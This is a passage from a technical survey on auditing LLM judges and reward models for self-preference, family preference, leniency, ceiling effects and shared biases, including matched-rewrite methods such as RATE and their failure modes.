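The design almost guarantees this stability, so it is weaker support than it seems. Every answer has one judge from its own family and three from other families, so sharing a family with the judge cannot be correlated with the answer's quality. Adding a measure of quality should leave the coefficient nearly unchanged, apart from the small rise that any good predictor tends to cause in this kind of model. The check confirms that the crossing removed quality differences between sources. It does not show which judges were right, and Awuni and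 colleagues did not use the human verdicts to find out.

### When an interaction is not bias

A positive interaction shows that a judge values its family's answers more than the rest of the panel does. The judge may be overrating them, or the rest of the panel may be underrating them, and the scores are the same in both cases.

Differences in competence can produce this pattern. Suppose a family of models solves a fifth of some set of problems by a correct but obscure method. The family's own judge can follow the method and gives those solutions 9 out of 10, while the other judges cannot and give them 5. All the judges agree on the remaining problems. The family's judge then scores the family 0.8 points higher on average than the other judges do, and the whole difference comes from the other judges' mistake. The same interaction appears when a whole family, including its judge, takes Sydney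 for the capital of Australia, but in that case the family's judge is wrong.

Judges may also apply different standards. If one company trains its models to treat thorough answers as helpful and another trains its models to prefer short ones, each company's judge will favour its own models' answers. As with house style, this preference is an error only if the written standard rules it out.

To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs trusted judgments of the answers on which the family's judge and the rest of the panel disagree, not of every answer. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, for example, physicians could learn more from reviewing the GPT-5.6 Terra answers on which Terra and the other judges disagreed most than from reviewing a random sample.

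### Removing leniency from ratings

Ratings must be corrected for each judge's leniency, which can have a large effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve model judges score essays from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient and the strictest judge differed by 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the reference scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. An auditor who selected judges by correlation and then compared their raw scores for one source of answers could easily mistake a lenient judge for a biased one.

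The usual correction is a difference in differences. It takes how much higher a judge scores its own family than the other judges do, then subtracts the same difference for sources unrelated to any judge. Suppose a judge gives its family 8 where the others give 7, and gives unrelated sources 7 where the others give 6.5. The judge is 0.5 points more lenient in general, so only 0.5 points of the 1-point gap for its family is extra favour.

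*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as emotional companions, uses this method with three judges. For each conversation, it subtracts the other judges' average from the judge's score, which removes the effects of the system's quality and the conversation's difficulty. The baseline is the systems that are not from any of the three judges' families. If it included systems from the other judges' families, it would be too low whenever those judges inflated the scores of such systems. GPT-5.1's score exceeded the other judges' average by 0.17 rating points more for OpenAI's systems than for the baseline systems in English, and by 0.26 more in Chinese, even after the researchers excluded GPT-5.1's own answers.

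### Adding human scores to the comparison

Instead of other model judges, *Play Favorites* uses people as the second opinion. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness and factual correctness. Three trained annotators scored every answer too. The regression predicts the score a model judge gives from the average human score $S$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + s_j\,[\text{own answer}] + f_j\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d$$

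The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how steeply its scores rise with the human ones. Each term in square brackets equals 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise, so $s_j$ is the judge's self-preference and $f_j$ its preference for its relatives. The last term, $\eta_d$, adjusts for the criterion. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $s_j$ is 0.25 and we ignore the constants, an answer that people score 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

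The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted, largely because it marked them down on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured models from their own families, whereas Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so even small effects matter. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

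These results barely changed when the researchers controlled for length, dropped the two weakest models or used regressions designed for ordered ratings. They also replaced the human scores with scores from one model family at a time, leaving that family's judges and answers out of the regression, and found similar results. Human error is therefore unlikely to explain the main findings, unless the models used as references share the bias.

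As in the perplexity studies, noise in the human scores can still inflate the estimates. Suppose a fair judge writes answers that are 1 point better than average, but the annotators are so inconsistent that the fitted regression predicts a difference of only 0.6. The remaining 0.4 will be counted as self-preference. The method also assumes that people and model judges share every bias other than self-preference. If a judge favours long answers more than people do but writes short ones, that bias can hide its self-preference.

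### Papers and reviews written with language models

Scientific conferences offer a natural version of the crossed design, since authors and reviewers may both use language models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They classified a text as model-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had produced more than 15% of it. At one of the conferences, ICLR, the average ratings in 2024 and 2025 were:

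| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Both kinds of paper got higher scores from model-assisted reviews than from other reviews, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for model-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area gave an estimate of 0.376, with an interval well above zero. This looks like the interaction that family preference would produce.

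But the four cells contain different papers. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared only 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, and subtracted one rating from the other for each paper. The interaction fell to 0.096 (p = 0.058).

They attribute the original result to two facts about weak papers. Model-assisted reviews rated low-quality papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, a gap that disappeared for strong papers. Model-assisted papers were also more common among the weak ones, at 6.2% of the lowest group and 2.2% of the highest. A reviewer who is generous to all weak papers will therefore seem to favour model-assisted ones.

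Reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone show this more clearly, because it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would be 1.38 points above human reviewers' average for human papers and 2.35 above their average for model-assisted papers, and so would appear to favour model-assisted papers by 0.97 points. GPT-4o's actual gap was 0.63 points on a sample of ICLR papers, and slightly below zero among accepted papers.

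Some real favouritism could remain. In regressions by quality group, the interaction was about 0.5 and statistically significant for papers of middling quality. The stricter comparison within papers showed no significant effect in any group, but each group had only 29 to 173 model-assisted papers, too few to detect a modest preference reliably.

### Ceilings and floors

A rating scale can create an interaction even when judges differ only in how lenient they are. Suppose a strict judge gives a strong source 9 out of 10 and a weak source 6, and a lenient judge would score both 2 points higher. The scale stops at 10, so the lenient judge gives them 10 and 8, and the gap between the sources shrinks from 3 points to 2.

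| | Strong source | Weak source |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 9 | 6 |
| Lenient judge without a ceiling | 11 | 8 |
| Lenient judge on a 10-point scale | 10 | 8 |
| Recorded leniency | 1 | 2 |

The difference in differences is now 1 point in favour of the weak source. If the lenient judge belongs to the weak source's family, an auditor will report a family preference that doesn't exist. If the lenient judge belongs to the strong source's family, the ceiling will hide up to 1 point of real preference.

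This can happen even when averages are well below the maximum. If half of a source's answers deserve 9 and half deserve 5, the lenient judge gives them 10 and 7. The average is only 8.5, but the recorded leniency is 1.5 points instead of 2. A judge may also limit its own scores by using only part of the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that on the same five-point scale, one judge may use all five values while another in effect uses only three.

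*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated questionnaires. The underlying scores contained no interactions, but rounding them to the answer scale created some. A test that should raise a false alarm in about 5% of datasets then found at least one interaction in 18% to 100% of them, depending on the setting. When the researchers removed the interactions that rounding had created but kept the rounding noise, the test behaved as intended. The interactions it had found therefore exist in the recorded scores, but they are not evidence that a judge favours anyone.

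In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, changing the judge altered many of the conclusions. With one judge, 22 of 24 comparisons between test and control conversations were significant, and one pointed in the unexpected direction. With another judge, 12 were significant and eight pointed in the unexpected direction, mostly where the control scores had been lowest, which the researchers attribute to a floor effect. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so comparing their rankings would not have revealed the problem.

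Auditors can look at the full distribution of scores instead of the averages, and check whether the result holds without the answers near either end of the scale. A reversal between judges is more convincing than a difference in the size of their gaps. If one judge consistently scores answer 1 above answer 2 and another consistently does the opposite, a ceiling cannot be the cause, because it can shrink a lead to a tie but cannot reverse it. For outcomes with natural limits, *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) recommends models that build in those limits, such as logistic regression.

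### Rasch models of raters

Educational researchers have long used a model of this kind to compare examiners. The many-facet Rasch model describes the choice between neighbouring points on the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the log-odds that rater $j$ gives text $n$ the rating $k$ instead of $k-1$ on question $i$ as

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

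Here $\theta_n$ is the amount of the measured property in the text, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching point $k$. Severity is leniency with the sign reversed.

Under the model, the gap between strict and lenient raters shrinks near the top of the scale. Suppose two raters differ in severity by 1 and are choosing between a 4 and a 5. For a text where the lenient rater's log-odds of choosing the 5 are 1, the lenient rater chooses it 73% of the time and the strict rater 50%. For a much better text, where the lenient rater's log-odds are 4, they choose it 98% and 95% of the time. The same difference in severity explains both gaps, without an interaction. This works only if the raters use the scale in the same way apart from their severity. If one of them never gives a score below 3, the model must include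 separate values of $\tau_k$ for each rater.

Adding a term for each combination of rater and text group measures the interaction between them. Sachdeva and Boudol used such terms to study how nine language models rated the hatefulness of 5,990 social media comments aimed at 14 identity groups. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments aimed at Muslims as more hateful than each model's general severity would predict.

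They could detect a tendency shared by all nine models because human ratings had already fixed each comment's $\theta$. If they had estimated $\theta$ from the models' ratings instead, the same tendency would have raised the estimated hatefulness of those comments.

### Biases that every judge shares

The same thing happens in any crossed design without an outside standard, and it is the design's main limit. Let $q_c$ be the true quality of source $c$, measured from the average, and let $h_c$ be an amount that every judge adds to it for reasons other than quality. The score is then

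$$Y_{jc} = \mu + a_j + (q_c + h_c) + g_{jc}$$

The terms in the bracket affect the scores only through their sum, so comparing judges cannot separate them. If all four judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues overvalued Qwen's formatting by 5 points, Qwen's standing would be 5 points too high, but its measured lift would not change, because the column comparison removes the shared bias together with the quality.

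Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, make the same point about a measure of how far AI could help with different jobs. Nine models rated 1,100 pairs of a task and an occupation. They divide each rating into the true value, a deviation common to all the models, one particular to the rater's company or version, and a remainder specific to that rater and item. Differences between the items accounted for three-quarters of the variance, and differences between the raters for the other quarter. Averaging all nine models' ratings raised the reliability from 0.75 to 0.96.

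That 0.96 means another panel with similar habits would produce nearly the same ratings. It doesn't show that the ratings are right, because the deviation the models share is part of the three-quarters that looks like signal. Henseke and colleagues suggest that such a deviation might arise because the models probably all trained on the same public discussion of which jobs AI will change, and so may repeat the beliefs expressed in it. They can't tell from their data whether this happened or how large the effect is.

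*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) looked for a shared bias by comparing model judges with people. The 25 models answered questions about their own behaviour, and then people and three model judges rated samples of that behaviour. No judge rated models from its own company, so a judge's preference for its own model family could not affect the result. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting.

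One explanation is that the judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions reflect the same idea of good assistant behaviour, which people do not share. Noise in the human ratings does not easily explain the gap, since correcting for it raises the human correlation only to 0.26. But the evidence is weak. The difference appeared on one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.04 before correcting for multiple tests, and Contreras could not rule out that a single common factor explains all three sets of scores. If the shared idea is real, adding judges or checking their agreement would not reveal it.

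There is stronger evidence that model judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth, given an average error correlation $\rho$, is

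$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When every model was wrong, about half of the errors were false reports of a contradiction, although few of the items contained one. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

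These results show that shared bias is plausible, but they do not measure how much it helps one family, because correlated errors do not have to favour any particular source of answers. Better or more varied judges may not remove this bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between prompted language models and decision models, a different type of automated judge. Possible causes it lists include shared training, literal reading of the instructions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data could not separate them.

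A crossed panel can include people as another judge. A bias common to all the models then appears as an interaction between models and people, as in the product-description experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed. This interaction requires the same caution as any other, because the human judges may be the ones who are wrong.

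## Matched rewrites and how to correct their errors

Auditors can reveal a bias that all judges share by changing the answers, which comparing the judges with each other cannot do. If an auditor makes an answer longer without changing its content, its quality should stay the same, so any change in a judge's score shows how much that judge rewards length. The longer version is a matched rewrite, which should differ from the original in only one attribute. Such rewrites are hard to produce. Auditors usually have a language model write them, and language models rarely make only the requested change.

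### Tests with a single rewrite

Ye and colleagues tested six judges with single rewrites. They had GPT-4-Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each of 500 mathematics and science questions, then lengthen the worse one while keeping its content. A judge's robustness rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict stays the same after the change. The rate was 97.7% for GPT-4o but only 90.0% for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT judged the unaltered pairs twice, it gave the same verdict on 99.8% of them, so random variation explains little of the difference.

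The results for emotion are harder to interpret. GPT-4o kept its verdict in 24.3% of pairs when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in an angry tone, and in 98.7% when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the worse one that way. Ye and colleagues conclude that judges tend to resist emotional wording. But an angry solution to a mathematics problem may be a worse solution, and GPT-4-Turbo may have muddled the reasoning while adding the anger. The robustness rate does not distinguish these causes from bias against the tone.

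### Why one rewrite misleads

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built an example in *RATE* that makes the rewriter's side effects easy to see. They asked whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. One of the altered reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model gave it −7.6.

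GPT-4o was told to make the review start with a consonant and change nothing else. It cut the first two words, so the review began with "Great", but it also corrected the typos. The reward rose 2 points, to −5.6. The typo corrections caused the rise, but someone comparing only these two versions would attribute it to the change from a vowel to a consonant. Using more reviews would not remove this error, because GPT-4o corrects typos in nearly all of them.

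### Rewriting twice

The remedy that Reber and colleagues propose is to rewrite the text a second time and ignore the original. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), works as follows:

1. Take an answer and record whether it has the attribute of interest.
2. Have a language model rewrite it so that it loses the attribute, or gains it if it was missing, with an instruction to change nothing else.
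3. Have the same model rewrite the new text back to the original state of the attribute.
4. Score both rewritten texts, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

Let $R(y)$ be the reward for text $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute ($w = 1$) or without it ($w = 0$). The difference for answer $i$ is

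$$
\delta_i =
\begin{cases}
R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 0)\big) & \text{if } y_i \text{ had the attribute} \\[4pt]
R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)\big) & \text{if it did not}
\end{cases}
$$

In the example, GPT-4o's second rewrite began "It was great to see some of my favorite stars" and also scored −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference between their scores is correctly zero.

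To see why the side effects cancel, split the reward into two parts. Let $A(w, z)$ be the part that depends on the attribute $w$ and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, $z$, such as the topic. Let $B(\xi)$ be the part that depends on features the rewriter may change by accident, $\xi$, such as typos. For an answer that had the attribute, the three texts get these rewards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
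\text{original:} \quad & A(1, z) + B(\xi_0) \\
\text{first rewrite:} \quad & A(0, z) + B(\xi_1) \\
\text{second rewrite:} \quad & A(1, z) + B(\xi_2)
\end{aligned}
$$

A single-rewrite test subtracts the second line from the first, and RATE subtracts the second line from the third:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{single rewrite:} \quad & A(1, z) - A(0, z) + B(\xi_0) - B(\xi_1) \\
\text{RATE:} \quad & A(1, z) - A(0, z) + B(\xi_2) - B(\xi_1)
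\end{aligned}
$$

The effect of the attribute is $A(1, z) - A(0, z)$. In the typo example, $B(\xi_0)$ is 2 points lower than $B(\xi_1)$, and the single-rewrite test wrongly includes that gap in the vowel's effect. RATE's leftover term, $B(\xi_2) - B(\xi_1)$, averages zero assuming that the rewriter's side effects come from the same distribution in both directions and that the reward is additive, so that a side effect changes the reward by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute.

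Even large side effects don't affect the comparison, as long as they appear in both rewritten texts. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to get a vowel at the start, and then to "My ex-girlfriend" to remove it, so both rewrites contain the added "ex-".

### What the method found

As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words in the vowel reviews, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative. So did the naive estimate, which compares the average rewards of the two groups of reviews. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

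In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that separates positive film reviews from negative ones, for which length should hardly matter. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate followed this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change.

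Auditors can run the same check when they don't know the true effect. They select answers to strengthen an accidental correlation in the sample. This doesn't change the reward model, so a sound estimate should stay roughly constant. RATE passed this check for the effect of helpfulness on the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM. The check can expose a bad estimate, but an estimate that is always wrong by the same amount would still pass.

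For several widely used reward models, naive estimates of how much length, complexity and helpfulness affect reward were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. Long answers tend to differ from short ones in other ways that earn reward. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to remove an earlier model's biases, including its bias towards length. By RATE's estimates, the new model reduced those biases less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

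The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from the length test with their ArmoRM rewards. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average reward for length of 0.019, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of the apparent effect can come from the rewriting.

Length is also difficult for this method. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it has to drop details, and it can't recover them when it lengthens the text again. The method then compares a short text with a padded one. This comparison is suited to testing whether a reward model rewards length for its own sake, but it doesn't show whether the model should score naturally long answers higher.

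### When the errors do not cancel

Both assumptions can fail. Suppose the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The side effect then depends on the direction of the rewrite, so RATE counts the reward for bullet points as an effect of length. Or suppose a reward model gives an extra point for a citation in clean prose but nothing for one in text full of typos. The reward is then not additive, and RATE reports an effect of 1 point even if every original is full of typos, because it compares only clean texts.

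Side effects can also build up. Suppose each rewrite polishes the text a little more, adding 0.3 to the reward. If an answer started with the attribute, its second rewrite is the version that has the attribute, so RATE overstates the effect by 0.3. If it started without the attribute, the second rewrite is the version that lacks it, so RATE understates the effect by 0.3. These errors cancel in a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of answer. Reber and colleagues still recommend considering the two groups' effects separately, because the true effects can differ. A gap between the two estimates may therefore reflect accumulated polish, a real difference, or both.

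Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured one side effect that can build up in this way, a change in how certain a sentence sounds. Five models paraphrased single sentences, and GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the paraphrase or the original sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did. The paraphrases changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports, depending on the model. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

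For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase, and further rounds added little. RATE depends on this pattern, because it makes both of its texts about equally overconfident. But the change kept growing in the radiology sentences, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the second rewrite of a medical answer would have an advantage over the first.

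A paraphrase that changes the certainty of a claim can also change the quality of the text. One radiology report described a finding that might be due to lung disease or something else, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed it to lung disease. A judge would be right to score the paraphrase lower, but a test that assumes equal quality would count the lower score as bias. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 altered it in 27% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Haiku.

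Better instructions reduce the average error more than the errors in individual texts. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of altered scientific findings fell only from 51% to 40%, but increases and decreases became about equally common. Errors in both directions can average out over many answers, so an auditor could estimate a judge's general tendency but could not safely use a single pair to correct a single score.

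A rewrite cannot change some attributes without also changing the facts. When asked to make a positive sentence negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree qualifies someone to do into a list of what it does not. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. RATE would count this drop as a large effect of sentiment, although the reward may have fallen only because the new statement was false.

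### Checking that the content stayed the same

Researchers check rewrites in several ways, none fully satisfactory. A common method is to convert both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and see whether they are close together. *Beyond the Surface* used this method and found that its style rewrites overlapped closely with the originals. According to *AtomEval* (2026), however, embeddings can miss a small factual substitution, such as a different release year for a film. An embedding check would probably catch a rewrite that went off topic, but it might well miss a changed dose in a medical answer.

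A language model can also check the rewrites. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to alter the tone of company transcripts and a second instance of the same model to reject faulty versions. However, a model that introduces a distortion when rewriting may also fail to detect it when checking. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which adds or removes a feature to test what reward models respond to, had GPT-5-mini grade its own rewrites but added GPT-4.1-mini as a second grader. This gives some protection against errors that one model misses, but less against errors that both tend to miss.

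A control rewrite avoids part of the problem. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studied judges that had to find the step at which a recorded task went wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, at the step before it. Both versions contain the same model's prose, so paraphrased text alone can't explain a difference between them. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 61.1% of the 285 original records, 62.5% of those with that step paraphrased and 59.3% of the controls. The interval for the change in accuracy when the faulty step was paraphrased ran from −2.2 to +4.9 points, which rules out a strong dependence on wording but not a modest one.

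Reber and colleagues mostly checked the rewrites by reading them, and they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. For an audit that matters, it would be better to take a random sample of pairs and have people who don't know the scores mark each one whose meaning changed. The auditor can then repeat the analysis without the faulty pairs, or estimate how common such faults are in the rest.

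### One quality value for two versions

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* uses a paired rendering design without a general-purpose rewriter. Xu and colleagues had proved that verdicts on unrelated answers contain no information about how much a judge rewards length. They therefore wrote two versions of each overview of the Moon with the same statements, one terse and one elaborated with the empty, authoritative-sounding clauses from their first test.

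Both versions of content $k$ share a single quality value, $\theta_k$. If the judge compares them with the elaborated one first, the log-odds that it picks the elaborated one are

$$(\theta_k + c) - \theta_k + \kappa = c + \kappa$$

where $c$ is the reward for elaboration and $\kappa$ is the preference for the first position. Quality has dropped out, and showing the pair in both orders separates $c$ from $\kappa$. The move that made the unpaired design fail, raising the quality of every long answer and lowering $c$ to match, is no longer possible. It would need two different qualities for the same content.

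If a judge picks the elaborated version 73% of the time once the effect of order is removed, then $c$ is 1. In the earlier two-answer example, the long answer led by 0.6 in apparent quality, which was consistent with three explanations. When $c$ is 1, only the third fits, in which the long answer is worse by 0.4.

Xu and colleagues repeated their likelihood test on this design, again moving $c$ up to 1 either side of its best estimate:

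| Number of contents, each in two versions | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate quality for each version (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One quality for both versions (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

The two rows use the same verdicts and differ only in whether the analysis treats the two versions as equally good, so the 172.7 nats depend entirely on that premise. A prior on quality can still pull the estimate towards zero. With 40 contents, a weak prior moved it by an average of 0.09 and a strong one by 0.66. Unlike in the unpaired design, the analyst can detect this shift by comparing the estimate with one made without a prior.

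### Whether elaboration adds quality

If elaboration adds an amount $e$ to quality, the log-odds become $e + c + \kappa$, and the verdicts determine only the sum of $e$ and $c$. The earlier ambiguity returns, but to resolve it an auditor now needs to know only whether the added clauses improve the Moon overviews, not how good the overviews are.

By definition, the elaborating clauses don't improve the quality of these overviews, because only the true and false statements count towards it. Whether they improve quality by a broader standard is less certain. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content, but it penalised padding with obvious filler. So it responded to the appearance of substance, and clauses that look substantial to a judge may also seem useful to some readers. The clauses can do harm too, because sounding authoritative makes a false statement more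 misleading.

The premise would clearly fail for ordinary variation in length. In SummEval, for example, correcting for length made the ranking worse, probably because the extra words carried extra information. A value of $c$ measured with empty clauses therefore may not apply to naturally long answers. An auditor should check it against some trusted comparisons of such answers before subtracting it from their scores.

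### Rewrites for a panel of judges

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use pairs of this kind to find biases that a whole panel shares. They show a panel the original and the altered version of an answer and record the change in every judge's score. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes for pair $i$, they compute

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Delta_i \Delta_i^{\top}$$

over all $M$ pairs. This is a table with a row and a column for each judge. The entries on the diagonal are large for judges whose scores shift a lot. The other entries are large when two judges' scores shift together, which is the shared sensitivity that a crossed panel would mistake for quality. The method then reduces the influence of whatever shifts most.

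On Yelp reviews, the combined score had an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the best rival method. Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes rose from 60% to 65%. A rival method did slightly better on one of the twelve datasets, a collection of online comments. These gains depended on some trusted labels, which Shin and Sala used to choose the types of rewrite and the strength of the correction.

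Shin and Sala also calibrated the panel on formatting changes and tested it on answers to which GPT-4 had added references. This worked about as well (91% to 103%) as calibrating on the added references themselves. They suggest that different surface features affect the judges' scores in overlapping ways. But GPT-4 could also rephrase or expand the answers while adding references, so the judges may have been reacting partly to its rewriting.

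Rewrites can also be used to train a reward model instead of testing it. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) have a language model improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. Because other features may change at the same time, they also pair the same two texts with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither text answers that question, so the reward model learns to ignore remaining differences such as length. The method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%. An auditor could use the same pairing to test a judge. If the judge still prefers the rewrite under an unrelated question, it is not responding to how well the rewrite answers.

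### The rewriter's own familiarity

Rewriting causes a problem when the suspected bias is familiarity. A text that GPT-4o has rewritten contains GPT-4o's habits, so it may be familiar to judges related to GPT-4o, whatever attribute the auditor meant to change. One of the eight printed answers in the length test was a casual explanation of how video games developed, with sentences that started in lower case. ArmoRM scored it 0.117. The longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened again scored 0.147. RATE's estimate of the length effect here is 0.007. The other 0.031 is the difference between the two short texts, the original and GPT-4o's version. All four answers that started out short gained in this way, by 0.014 to 0.031.

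RATE is designed to discard that gap. Its algebra includes the rewriter's style in $\xi$, and both of the texts it compares have that style. This is useful for measuring the effect of length, but it removes the effect an auditor of familiarity wants to measure. Asking the rewriter for an unfamiliar style only partly helps, because the comparison would then be between more and less familiar texts by the same model, and would probably understate the effect.

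The discarded comparison between the original and its round-trip rewrite can be put to use if several families of judges score both. What follows is an inference from the algebra, not an experimental result. Suppose people wrote the originals, and let $D_{jr}$ be the change in judge $j$'s score when rewriter $r$ takes a text through the round trip. Then

$$D_{jr} = q_r + h_r + g_{jr}$$

where $q_r$ is the change in the text's quality, $h_r$ is what every judge adds for the rewriter's prose regardless of quality, and $g_{jr}$ is what this judge adds beyond that. Here are invented changes for judges from three families and rewriters from two of them:

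| | Rewriter from A | Rewriter from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from A | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judge from B | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Judge from C | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each rewriter gains an extra 0.5 from the judge of its own family. All the judges saw the same texts, so corrected typos and lost details can't explain this unless the judges value those changes differently. This is stronger evidence of family preference than an ordinary crossed panel provides. A judge that understands an obscure but correct method will give high marks to both the original and the rewrite, so its better understanding doesn't affect the difference between the two scores. In an ordinary panel, that understanding would look like family preference.

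The 0.7 that rewriter A gains from the unrelated judges may come from better prose or from a preference for machine-written text that all three judges share. Human ratings of the same pairs would help separate these effects, though the human raters could also be wrong. If all three judges had raised their scores by 0.7, there would be no sign of family-specific familiarity, but a shared preference could still be inflating every score.

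The result also depends on who wrote the originals. If the judge's own model wrote them, a rewrite by that model changes their familiarity little, so the test will show little effect. In the length test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the answers, lengthened them and served as one of the judges. Rewriting such answers with a model from another family would make them less familiar to the judge, just as rewriting can hide who wrote a text.

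A judge may also overlook errors introduced by a rewriter from its own model family. If models in one family tend to drop the same hedges, that family's judge may not detect the omissions, while other judges do and lower the text's score. The extra 0.5 would then reflect this failure to detect omissions rather than a preference for familiar prose. Using only pairs that people have checked for changes in meaning would reduce this risk. If familiarity is the only question, a single paraphrase would also work better than a round trip because it gives the rewriter one fewer chance to alter the content.

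## Transferring style and swapping author labels

A judge may recognize its own model's answer by the wording, such as a habit of opening with "It depends on several factors". It may also respond to deeper choices typical of an author, such as which migraine treatments to mention and which one to recommend. Or someone may tell the judge who wrote the answer. Ordinary answers mix wording with deeper choices, so to separate the two, researchers have put one author's content into another's style and have given judges material that contains none of the author's own prose. They have also attached true and false author labels to identical texts.

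### The self-recognition hypothesis

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which was better and, in a separate prompt, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

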